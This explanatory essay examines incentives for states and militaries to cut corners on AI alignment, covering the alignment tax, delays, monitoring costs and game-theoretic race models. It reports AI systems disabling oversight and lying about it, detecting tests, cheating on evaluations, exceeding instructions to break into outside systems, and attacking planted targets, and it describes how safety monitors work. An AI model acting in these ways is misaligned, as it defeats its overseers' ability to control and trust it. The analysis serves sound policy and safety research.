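# Incentives for National Governments and Militaries to Skimp on AI Alignment

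## What would it mean for a state to skimp on AI alignment?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or legitimate operators intend, even when nobody is watching it. This work takes time and money, and it can make the system less capable. Governments and their armed forces face these drawbacks whenever they build, commission or deploy advanced AI. A government that fears falling behind a rival has a motive to cut the work short, but it also has a motive to do it properly, because a weapon or intelligence system that pursues something other than its orders endangers its owners. Whether states would do this work depends on how these motives balance and on what exactly the work involves.

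### Alignment and its price

Researchers disagree about whose intentions should count in alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment on which over 30 countries and international organisations advised, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, but leaves open whether those humans are developers, users or society as a whole. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on other people, from social alignment, where its goals take account of everyone it affects. Direct alignment is the relevant sense for state incentives, because an air force may badly want a system that does what its officers mean and care very little about social alignment. A definition that merged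 the two would classify every objectionable military use of AI as a technical failure.

Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment that illustrates misalignment. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal. Nobody could have seen this during training, because the right goal and the wrong one led to the same spot. Misalignment can also come from the feedback that developers give. In another experiment, training on human ratings made AI systems better at convincing the raters that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

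The clause about nobody watching is there because models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. A model that behaves well in tests may behave differently afterwards, so a developer needs more than test scores to know whether it is aligned.

That extra effort is part of the alignment tax, the time, money or capability given up to have an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since much of the tax takes the form of developer time, computing power and weaker performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which credits the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system rather than an equivalent unaligned one. Suppose a defence ministry could have a model for planning supply convoys ready in ten months, or in thirteen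 with full alignment training and testing. The aligned version plans a little more slowly because it checks with an officer before any step that is hard to undo. The tax is the three extra months, the cost of the extra work, and the lost speed.

A careful developer accepts that tax, while a careless one avoids some or all of it, perhaps by delivering the convoy planner at month ten, or at month eleven with a third of the work done. A developer can be careless in this sense without malice or ignorance, and the ministry's engineers may know exactly what they left out.

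Money spent on making a system more competent does not count toward the alignment tax, as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment on Paul Christiano's talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019). Christiano divided the problem of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects, and he applied the tax only to alignment. If a ministry spends a year teaching its AI planner to read maps more accurately, for example, that work is not part of the tax.

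The worst result of misalignment is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it. This would happen with the convoy planner if officers ordered a shutdown and the system kept issuing orders from copies of itself on servers they could not reach. Bengio and colleagues treat severe loss of control as hypothetical and report that experts disagree widely about it. Some find it implausible, while others think it could threaten human extinction. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have shown parts of this behaviour, disabling simulated oversight mechanisms and then making false statements about it.

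Misuse is harm done by people whose AI system does what they intend. If a security service tells a model to search private messages for critics of the government, and the model does so accurately, nobody has lost control of the model. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "bad principal problem", the principal being whoever the system is aligned with. Better alignment makes such a principal more dangerous. A state that doesn't skimp on alignment could therefore still use its AI systems to do a great deal of harm.

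### If alignment is very hard, or nearly free

Asking whether states would skimp on alignment presupposes that alignment methods work when developers apply them fully, so that the danger comes from developers who do not. Nobody has established that the methods work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) finds little scientific consensus on how hard it is to align very powerful systems, and quotes the AI company Anthropic's view that the difficulty could be anywhere "from very easy to impossible".

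If alignment is close to impossible, a government could fund every test its scientists asked for, wait out every delay, and still field a system that turned against its operators. Avoiding this would depend on whether the government was willing to forgo the system, which is a much larger sacrifice than three extra months. *Alignment Tax* calls the limiting case "Max Tax", where aligning the system means losing all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

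At the opposite extreme, "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to skimp. Alignment could even be an advantage. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which discusses systems built to comply with the law, raises the possibility of an "alignment subsidy", where assurance that a system behaves lawfully lowers the legal risk of using it, making it easier to deploy.

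*Senses of alignment by default* sorts opinion into five positions, from the belief that advanced intelligence leads to good behaviour to the belief that only drastic curbs on AI development can prevent catastrophe. Two of the more hopeful positions depend on outside pressure. In the first, companies avoid dangerous systems because they do not want to harm their customers or themselves. In the second, commercial motives are not enough, but employees' concerns, social norms and ordinary regulation make up the difference. Neither position applies to states without further argument. An army has no customers who can take their business elsewhere, and it can forbid its staff to speak in public. It has other reasons for caution, but whether they can replace these pressures is an open question.

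The essay gives the most weight to a middle position called "tractable alignment", in which deliberate effort is both necessary and sufficient to align AI. A state's incentives matter most in this case, because whether it makes that effort changes the outcome.

Doing some alignment work can be worse than doing none. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it but not safe enough for society to want it deployed. A ministry would probably not deploy a planning system that was plainly erratic. It would deploy one that had behaved well through six months of exercises, along with any faults the exercises failed to reveal. Guest and colleagues also note that much alignment work makes a system more useful to its owner, so developers will do that part for their own benefit. The temptation to skimp is strongest on the rest,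 which consists of checks for rare or hidden failures that don't improve everyday performance.

### Four roles of a state

A state can face the alignment tax when it builds its own models, buys and adapts commercial ones, sponsors national companies, or regulates companies it neither owns nor funds. Large governments do several of these at once.

A state that builds its own AI can skimp in all the same ways as any other developer. It can shorten alignment training, cancel tests, ignore a worrying result, or set a delivery date that leaves no time for evaluation. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told US national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but allowed them to develop their own where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product.

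Given that order of preference, a military will usually buy a model and adapt it. Someone else has already paid some of the alignment tax on that model, which lowers the buyer's costs but also makes skimping harder to see. The military may retrain the model on classified material and never repeat the vendor's alignment tests on the altered version. It may remove safeguards that slow the work down, or skip its own test and evaluation, the checks a military requires before it fields a system. It can also give the model more freedom to act. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control, namely how critical the systems it touches are, what resources it can reach, and which actions it is permitted to take. They add that deployers may face pressure to spend less on safeguards of this kind when they are costly or slow to develop.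 Moving a model from drafting reports to directing air defences changes all three features, even if the model itself stays the same.

As a sponsor, a state supplies money, chips, electricity or guaranteed orders, and influences companies through the conditions it attaches. It skimps on alignment if, for example, its grants reward capability and early completion but pay nothing for alignment. A sponsor can also reduce safety without intending to. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* models developers racing to produce a new system and dividing their effort between safety and performance. Under some conditions in the model, more expensive computing power improves safety, because developers cut back on performance more than on safety. A government that makes computing cheap for its national champions could then make their systems less safe, even if it hoped to do the opposite. Subsidies for the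 more safety-conscious developers do not reliably help either, unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their rivals.

As a regulator, a state can skimp by requiring little of AI companies, or by exempting its own agencies and favoured companies from its rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to tell the government about plans to train models above a set amount of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. The new administration revoked it in January 2025. The revocation is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem, because the order never required any particular test. A company could comply with it while incurring little alignment tax, and companies that were already careful could continue as before once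 it was revoked.

### Limits on use, unreliable AI and misaligned AI

In the strict sense, a military skimps on alignment only when it fields misaligned AI. People arguing about military AI often confuse this with refusing a vendor's limits on use or fielding unreliable AI.

Limits on use are conditions that a vendor attaches to a sale. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved such limits. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that Anthropic had resisted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Such disputes are over who decides what an obedient system may do. If the military wins, the system does more of what its operators intend, so the danger is misuse.

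A model can be very obedient without being harmless, as an early version of GPT-4 showed. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, first to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues cite a tester who played an anti-AI radical while using the version between these two stages, and who reported that it suggested assassinating specific leaders of the field, by name. They observe that this version was in some sense more aligned than the finished product.

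A military can escape a vendor's limits by changing the contract, which leaves the model as it was, or by retraining the model until it stops refusing. Retraining may also change the model's behaviour in ways nobody asked for, so a military that retrains a model without testing it again has skimped on alignment as well.

Unreliable AI fails because it is not good enough at the task. Bengio and colleagues list models that cite nonexistent court cases and image classifiers that go wrong when the background lighting changes. A drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in fog fails in the same way. The mistake can kill people even though the drone was pursuing the intended goal.

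A misaligned AI competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, a navy might reward a maintenance system for lowering the number of reported faults, and the system might learn to keep faults out of the reports. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) also distinguishes harms caused by incompetence from those caused by misdirected competence, and argues that different threats pull alignment work in different directions. Greater capability would help a drone avoid confusing buses with troop carriers, but it would also make the maintenance system better at hiding faults. Early evidence reported by Bengio and colleagues suggests that more capable AI systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

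Commanders tend to notice unreliable equipment and have a strong incentive to get it fixed. They may not notice that a system is misaligned, particularly if it behaves well whenever it detects a test, so the ordinary military habit of rejecting equipment that doesn't work gives much less protection against misalignment.

The list of definitions in a White House memorandum includes several properties related to alignment, but not alignment itself. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not meant for. Both are mainly about competence, so an agency could fully meet a reliability requirement while learning nothing about what its system does unobserved. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour toward given objectives, comes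 closest to alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which operators rely on when alignment has failed.

The categories are hard to separate in practice. An investigator may be unable to tell whether a bad decision happened because the system lacked the skill or had the wrong goal, and one procurement programme can have all three problems. Fielding unreliable AI and refusing a vendor's limits can still both be evidence about a state's priorities, but the first is much stronger evidence. A military that rushes a system into service knowing that it often fails has shown that it will accept less assurance in exchange for speed, so it is unlikely to carry out subtler checks. A general who rejects any outside restriction, however, may insist all the more on a system that follows orders.

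There is little direct evidence about state programs, meaning AI development or deployment that a government runs, commissions or directs. Companies build most frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with nuclear weapons and space exploration, where governments were involved from early on. In the United States, a government-run project to build the most powerful AI is still a proposal. Militaries also keep much of their work secret, and the White House memorandum calls for a classified annex. Outsiders can examine mostly indirect evidence: procurement rules, budgets, official statements, and the conduct of the companies that states pay, protect or supervise. When a ministry deploys a well-aligned commercial model, the alignment may be due to the vendor, so it doesn't show whether the ministry would have paid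 for alignment itself.

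## What would alignment cost a government or military program?

A government that wants an aligned system must wait while engineers train and test it. This work takes computing power and staff time, as does monitoring the system once it is in service. The finished system may be less capable, and may refuse tasks that its operators want done. Some checks also need outside experts, whom secrecy rules can keep out. Companies face most of the same burdens, and nearly all the available figures come from them because they publish more than armies do.

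### Lost capability

Paul Christiano's idea of an alignment tax covered every cost of choosing an aligned system, but most experiments measure only lost performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study to Askell and colleagues, who found in 2021 that simple methods such as careful prompting did not hurt the performance of large models. In 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, its scores fell on several standard language tests. They recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original training material back in.

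*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score on the same tests afterwards. If a model solves 80 out of 100 problems before the training and 74 after it, the tax is six points. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same calculation with only reasoning tests, and counts no tax if the score stays the same or rises.

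Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, looked for this loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They first trained models to reason, which made the models less safe, and then trained them on examples of safe answers. The second step restored safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on DirectRefusal, a dataset of plain refusals, made the models safer than training on SafeChain, a dataset of safe answers with the reasoning written out, but it also lowered accuracy more. Huang and colleagues suspected that examples written by a similar model would reduce accuracy less, but in the case they checked, the gain in safety was smaller too.

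Later work disagrees about whether the loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss as unavoidable, and reports that a slight one remained even after researchers applied methods to reduce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the studies measure different things under particular training and testing conditions, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall. Several methods reduce the loss, such as freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning, or using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the material from which a model first learns language, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

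In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), researchers at Huawei measured how often attacks made each of 32 finished models misbehave. The three safest were all reasoning models, which also counts against a simple trade-off between safety and reasoning. This doesn't refute Huang and colleagues, because nobody knows how well those three would have reasoned without their safety training. The Huawei team also found that further training can systematically weaken a model's safety, so a military that retrains a commercial model on its own material may have to repeat alignment work the vendor had already done.

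These measurements also fit a military poorly because most of them count a model as safe when it declines harmful requests, which mainly protects against misuse. An artillery school needs a model that will discuss explosives but stay within its orders, and the benchmarks provide little evidence of what keeping it within its orders would cost. The true cost for a military could be lower or higher than the published figures.

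### Delay

OpenAI twice stopped work on its newest models in 2026 to make them safer. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers and extend its monitoring, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It held back its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, and the company also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its most capable model at the time.

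The second pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause in late September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). The company told reporters it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

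Both pauses delayed OpenAI, but only part of the delay was for alignment. Some of the work protected OpenAI's computers, and some made Astra harder for criminals to use. OpenAI also continued other research during the summer pause, so it lost less than two full weeks of progress.

The faster rivals improve, the more ground a program loses by delaying. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 110 days. A model has a time horizon of two hours if METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

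If that pace holds, a program that stops for d days falls behind by a factor of 2^(d/110). The last column below shows the delayed program's time horizon on the day its rival reaches 20 hours.

| Delay | Rival's lead | Delayed program's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 18.7 hours |
| 14 days | 9% | 18.3 hours |
| 30 days | 21% | 16.6 hours |
| 90 days | 76% | 11.3 hours |

The 14-day row matches the length of OpenAI's summer pause, and the 90-day row is close to the imaginary convoy planner's three extra months.

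The calculation assumes that both programs start level and improve at the same rate, that the rival never pauses, and that the delayed program never catches up. It also assumes that the delay stops all progress and overlaps with no other work. Overlap can greatly reduce the rival's lead. If a ministry needs 30 days for alignment tests but would have spent 20 of those days waiting for security approval of its servers anyway, the tests add only 10 days, and the rival's lead is about 6%, not 21%. Similarly, a program that tests one model while training the next fields each model late but doesn't fall further behind with each generation. If it instead halts everything for 30 days in each of four generations, it ends up 120 days behind, and its rival's horizon is more than twice as long.

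The doubling time looks fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the rival's lead after 90 days between 67% and 88%.

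It is less clear what a gap in time horizon means in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon 21% shorter than a rival's therefore does not make a program 21% less useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that AI agents do worse on messier work.

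Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. If real-world horizons double every 220 days, for instance, a 90-day delay gives the rival a horizon 33% longer. The table is probably a fair guide for a military hacking unit, whose work resembles some of METR's tasks, and too pessimistic for a unit that plans supply routes.

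A military that fields a system late may lose nothing in peacetime and a great deal in a war, and unlike a company that loses customers when it delivers late, it can't know in advance how much a delay will matter. Deadlines add to the pressure, since the Pentagon wants to deploy newly released models within 30 days. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, which would use up much of that time.

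### Computing power, staff and monitoring

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This monitoring still doesn't provide certainty. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning is not always an accurate account of its goals.

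OpenAI can absorb the overhead of safety monitoring more easily than a military can. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead, and a company that runs short of computing power can usually rent more. A classified network has a fixed number of approved servers. If a ministry uses 1,000 chips to run its models, equivalent monitoring needs about 200 more, and until someone installs them, the monitoring takes capacity from other missions. The staff who answer alerts also need security clearances. On a submarine, or a drone that has lost its radio link, there may be nobody to alert, and halting the system for half an hour could be more dangerous than letting it run.

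Paperwork also takes staff time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Armed forces already write a lot of similar documentation for aircraft and weapons, so they may adopt the practice more easily than a young company would.

At least one safeguard should burden a military less than a company. OpenAI no longer lets frontier models reach the internet during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). This makes it harder for a company to train models on live websites. Militaries already keep their classified systems off the public internet, so they would give up little.

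### Refusals and outside review

Refusals annoy a company's customers, but they can stop a military cyber unit from doing its main job, which is finding unknown flaws in other people's software. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the extra checks could also slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks unrelated to hacking. Deliberately removing a capability can also keep a unit from doing its job. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, left cyberattack material out of a model's training.

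Most of these refusals result from a vendor's limits on use, not from alignment, but officers who see only a stalled task may not tell the difference. They may come to view everything called "safety" as an obstacle, including the monitor that stops an agent from exceeding its orders.

Secrecy makes outside review harder, and the effect is already visible in companies. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how reviewing the reasoning helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating, neither of which test scores alone could have shown.

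A year later METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. A secret weapons program could forbid even that. It could instead hire evaluators with security clearances, but it would have far fewer people to choose from, and other scientists could not check their work.

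### Perceived cost and military value

Officials act on the expected cost of alignment because nobody knows the true cost until someone has done the work. Experts with similar technology can judge that cost differently. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A general who trusts METR's trend will expect a 90-day test to cost far more than a general who agrees with Naam would.

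People can easily overestimate the alignment tax, because delays and refusals are obvious to everyone who uses a system, whereas a failure that alignment work prevented leaves no trace. Fear of a rival can also make a small delay seem large. In the week that OpenAI announced its second pause, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it was leading China "by a lot". A large lead also leaves room for a short pause. An 11-day delay gives up very little of a one-year lead, but it may still look like surrender to a leader who values the size of the gap.

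Officials can also underestimate the alignment tax. A ministry that buys a well-aligned commercial model may assume alignment is free and budget nothing for new tests. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add and does little damage to capability. For a state, the technique must also look cheap to whoever approves the budget.

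Alignment can offset some of its drawbacks, because officers cannot make full use of a system they don't trust. Suppose an unaligned convoy planner could organise 100 deliveries a day, but officers who distrust it recheck every plan and complete only 70. An aligned planner that could organise 90, and needs an officer's approval only for steps that are hard to undo, might complete 85.

OpenAI, for example, gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the planted targets in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable hacker of the two, never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. A cyber command would want the same restraint, since an agent that strays into a neutral country's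 network could expose an operation or start a second conflict.

A model's restraint in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use if it can detect the test. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its safety documentation for Astra and reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The officers who stop rechecking the convoy planner's work save time only if their trust is justified, and finding out whether it is requires spending on testing and monitoring.

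## When does a race between states make it rational to cut safety?

A delay matters more to a state when a rival could use the time to finish first. Researchers usually study such contests with game theory, which assumes that each player picks whatever serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. They call a set of choices stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. If mutual care is not stable, a state has a reason to cut safety even when its rival is careful. In many models mutual care and mutual carelessness are both stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

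### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level and not on the other teams' precautions. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

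A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skimping improves a team's chance of winning. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by 1. If µ is 10, that will rarely change the winner, but if µ is 0.5, a reckless team beats any fully careful one. A high µ therefore means the alignment tax is small compared with differences in skill. Risk falls as µ rises, and when µ is close to 0, the only stable outcome is for every team to take no precautions.

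Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is the level of enmity. The added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so teams choose less safety when there is more enmity or more competitors.

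If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its margin over the runner-up, divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level the runner-up has nothing to gain by taking more risk.

With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
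| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak will skimp on safety, as will a leader that learns its rival is close. Lower enmity reduces the risk, and at e = 0.5 the 33% and 42% in the two-team column fall to 19% and 23%. Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

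Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case where nobody knows anything, since nobody could tell how hard AI would be to build. States that can compare frontier models on shared tests now know much more, and in this model of the race, that knowledge increases the danger.

### A worked example with two states

Suppose two equally capable states are racing to build a powerful military AI. Each can be careful and accept the alignment tax, or be careless. A careful winner causes a disaster 10% of the time, and a careless one 40%. The payoffs are the same as before: 1 for winning safely, 1 − e for a rival's safe victory, and 0 for a disaster. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. Assume for now that a careless state always beats a careful one.

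If both states are careful, each has an expected payoff of 0.9(1 − e/2). A state that switches to carelessness is certain to win the race and has an expected payoff of 0.6. Mutual care is therefore stable only if 0.9(1 − e/2) ≥ 0.6, or e ≤ 2/3. At e = 0.5, care is worth 0.675 and switching is worth 0.6, so both states stay careful. At e = 1, care is worth only 0.45, so both switch and get 0.30 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had stayed careful.

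If both states are careless, neither gains by becoming careful alone, whatever their level of enmity. The careful state would certainly lose the race, and its caution wouldn't make anyone safer, because its careless rival would build the AI.

Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's victory is relative to a disaster in this model, so a government can have a lower e without liking its rival any better. Suppose it values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −0.5. Defeat is then two-thirds of the way down from victory to disaster, so e is 2/3, and mutual care is only just stable. If the government thinks disaster is much worse than defeat, e is even lower.

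But carelessness rarely guarantees victory. Suppose a careless state beats a careful one with probability p, and that e = 1, the hardest case, where each state thinks its rival's victory is no better than a disaster. Against a careful rival, a state's expected value is 0.45 if it is careful and 0.6p if it is careless. Against a careless rival, its expected value is 0.9(1 − p) if it is careful and 0.30 if it is careless.

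| p | Payoffs if the rival is careful | Payoffs if the rival is careless | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Care 0.45, carelessness 0.36 | Care 0.36, carelessness 0.30 | Care, whatever the rival does |
| 0.70 | Care 0.45, carelessness 0.42 | Care 0.27, carelessness 0.30 | Whatever the rival chooses |
| 0.80 | Care 0.45, carelessness 0.48 | Care 0.18, carelessness 0.30 | Carelessness, whatever the rival does |

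For p up to 2/3, each state does best by being careful, whatever its rival does. Between 2/3 and 3/4, mutual care is stable only if each state trusts the other to be careful. Above 3/4, mutual care is unstable.

Even bitter rivals may therefore stay careful if the alignment tax is small. If skipping alignment work finishes a system only a week earlier and barely changes who wins, p stays close to one half. A state that skimped would quadruple the risk of disaster from its own system and gain almost nothing. With a large tax, p could exceed 3/4, and trust alone would then not be enough to keep both states careful.

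The result also depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Suppose one government thinks a careless winner has a 20% chance of causing disaster, while its rival puts the chance at 40%. At p = 0.7, the sceptical government expects 0.56 from skimping against a careful rival and 0.45 from staying careful, so it skimps. The more worried rival then faces a careless opponent and does better by skimping too. At p = 0.6, the sceptic would still skimp, but the worried state would stay careful.

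### Laggards, leaders and secrets

Rival states are seldom equally capable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two unequal states that could deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard with a realistic chance of winning cuts corners on safety, because a gamble is its best hope. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, by contrast, risk is highest when the teams are closest. Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas these states can wait and learn, and a state that has caught up has less need to gamble on a technology it doesn't understand.

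*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified AI race behaved somewhat like these laggards, in that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so their appetite for risk was not the only cause. The experiment is only weak evidence about governments, which decide more slowly and have far more to lose.

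A leader can deal with a dangerous laggard by offering it a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides prefer it to racing.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes risk compensation, in which making a technology safer encourages states to use more dangerous versions of it. In the two-state example, at e = 1 and p = 0.7, mutual care is stable and the chance of disaster is 10%. If engineers halve the danger of careless development, from 40% to 20%, carelessness becomes the best choice for both states and the chance of disaster doubles to 20%. If the engineers had reduced the danger to 5%, both states would still have been careless, but everyone would have been safer than before. Partial progress on alignment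 can therefore make disaster more likely if it reduces the danger of skimping just enough to encourage it.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revises Armstrong's conclusion about information. In Armstrong's model, the highest scorer always wins. Because research involves luck, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager gave every state some chance of winning and added a measure of how decisive a lead is. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities is worse than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, it helps because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

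In one of their examples, openness becomes the more dangerous condition at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, on a scale where complete safety means giving up 1 unit. If carelessness gave a state that lead in the two-state example, p would be just under 2/3, so even bitter rivals would stay careful.

The Cold War missile race shows how an unproven boast can make a rival speed up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviets hoped the United States would give up, but the Americans believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model imperfectly, because a state that learns it is far ahead should compete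 less, yet the United States had over 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. Missile numbers are also weak evidence of whether either country cut safety.

The first atomic bomb is a closer parallel. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. It went ahead with the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a shift from safety to speed. But the physicists still did some safety work during the war: they investigated Teller's fear and found such a disaster unlikely.

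### Models of the race to advanced AI

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human thinking tasks), presents a model in which competing states push alignment down to the lowest workable level. This result follows from the assumption that states value relative capability more than safety, because defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. A state that weighed the two dangers equally might choose differently.

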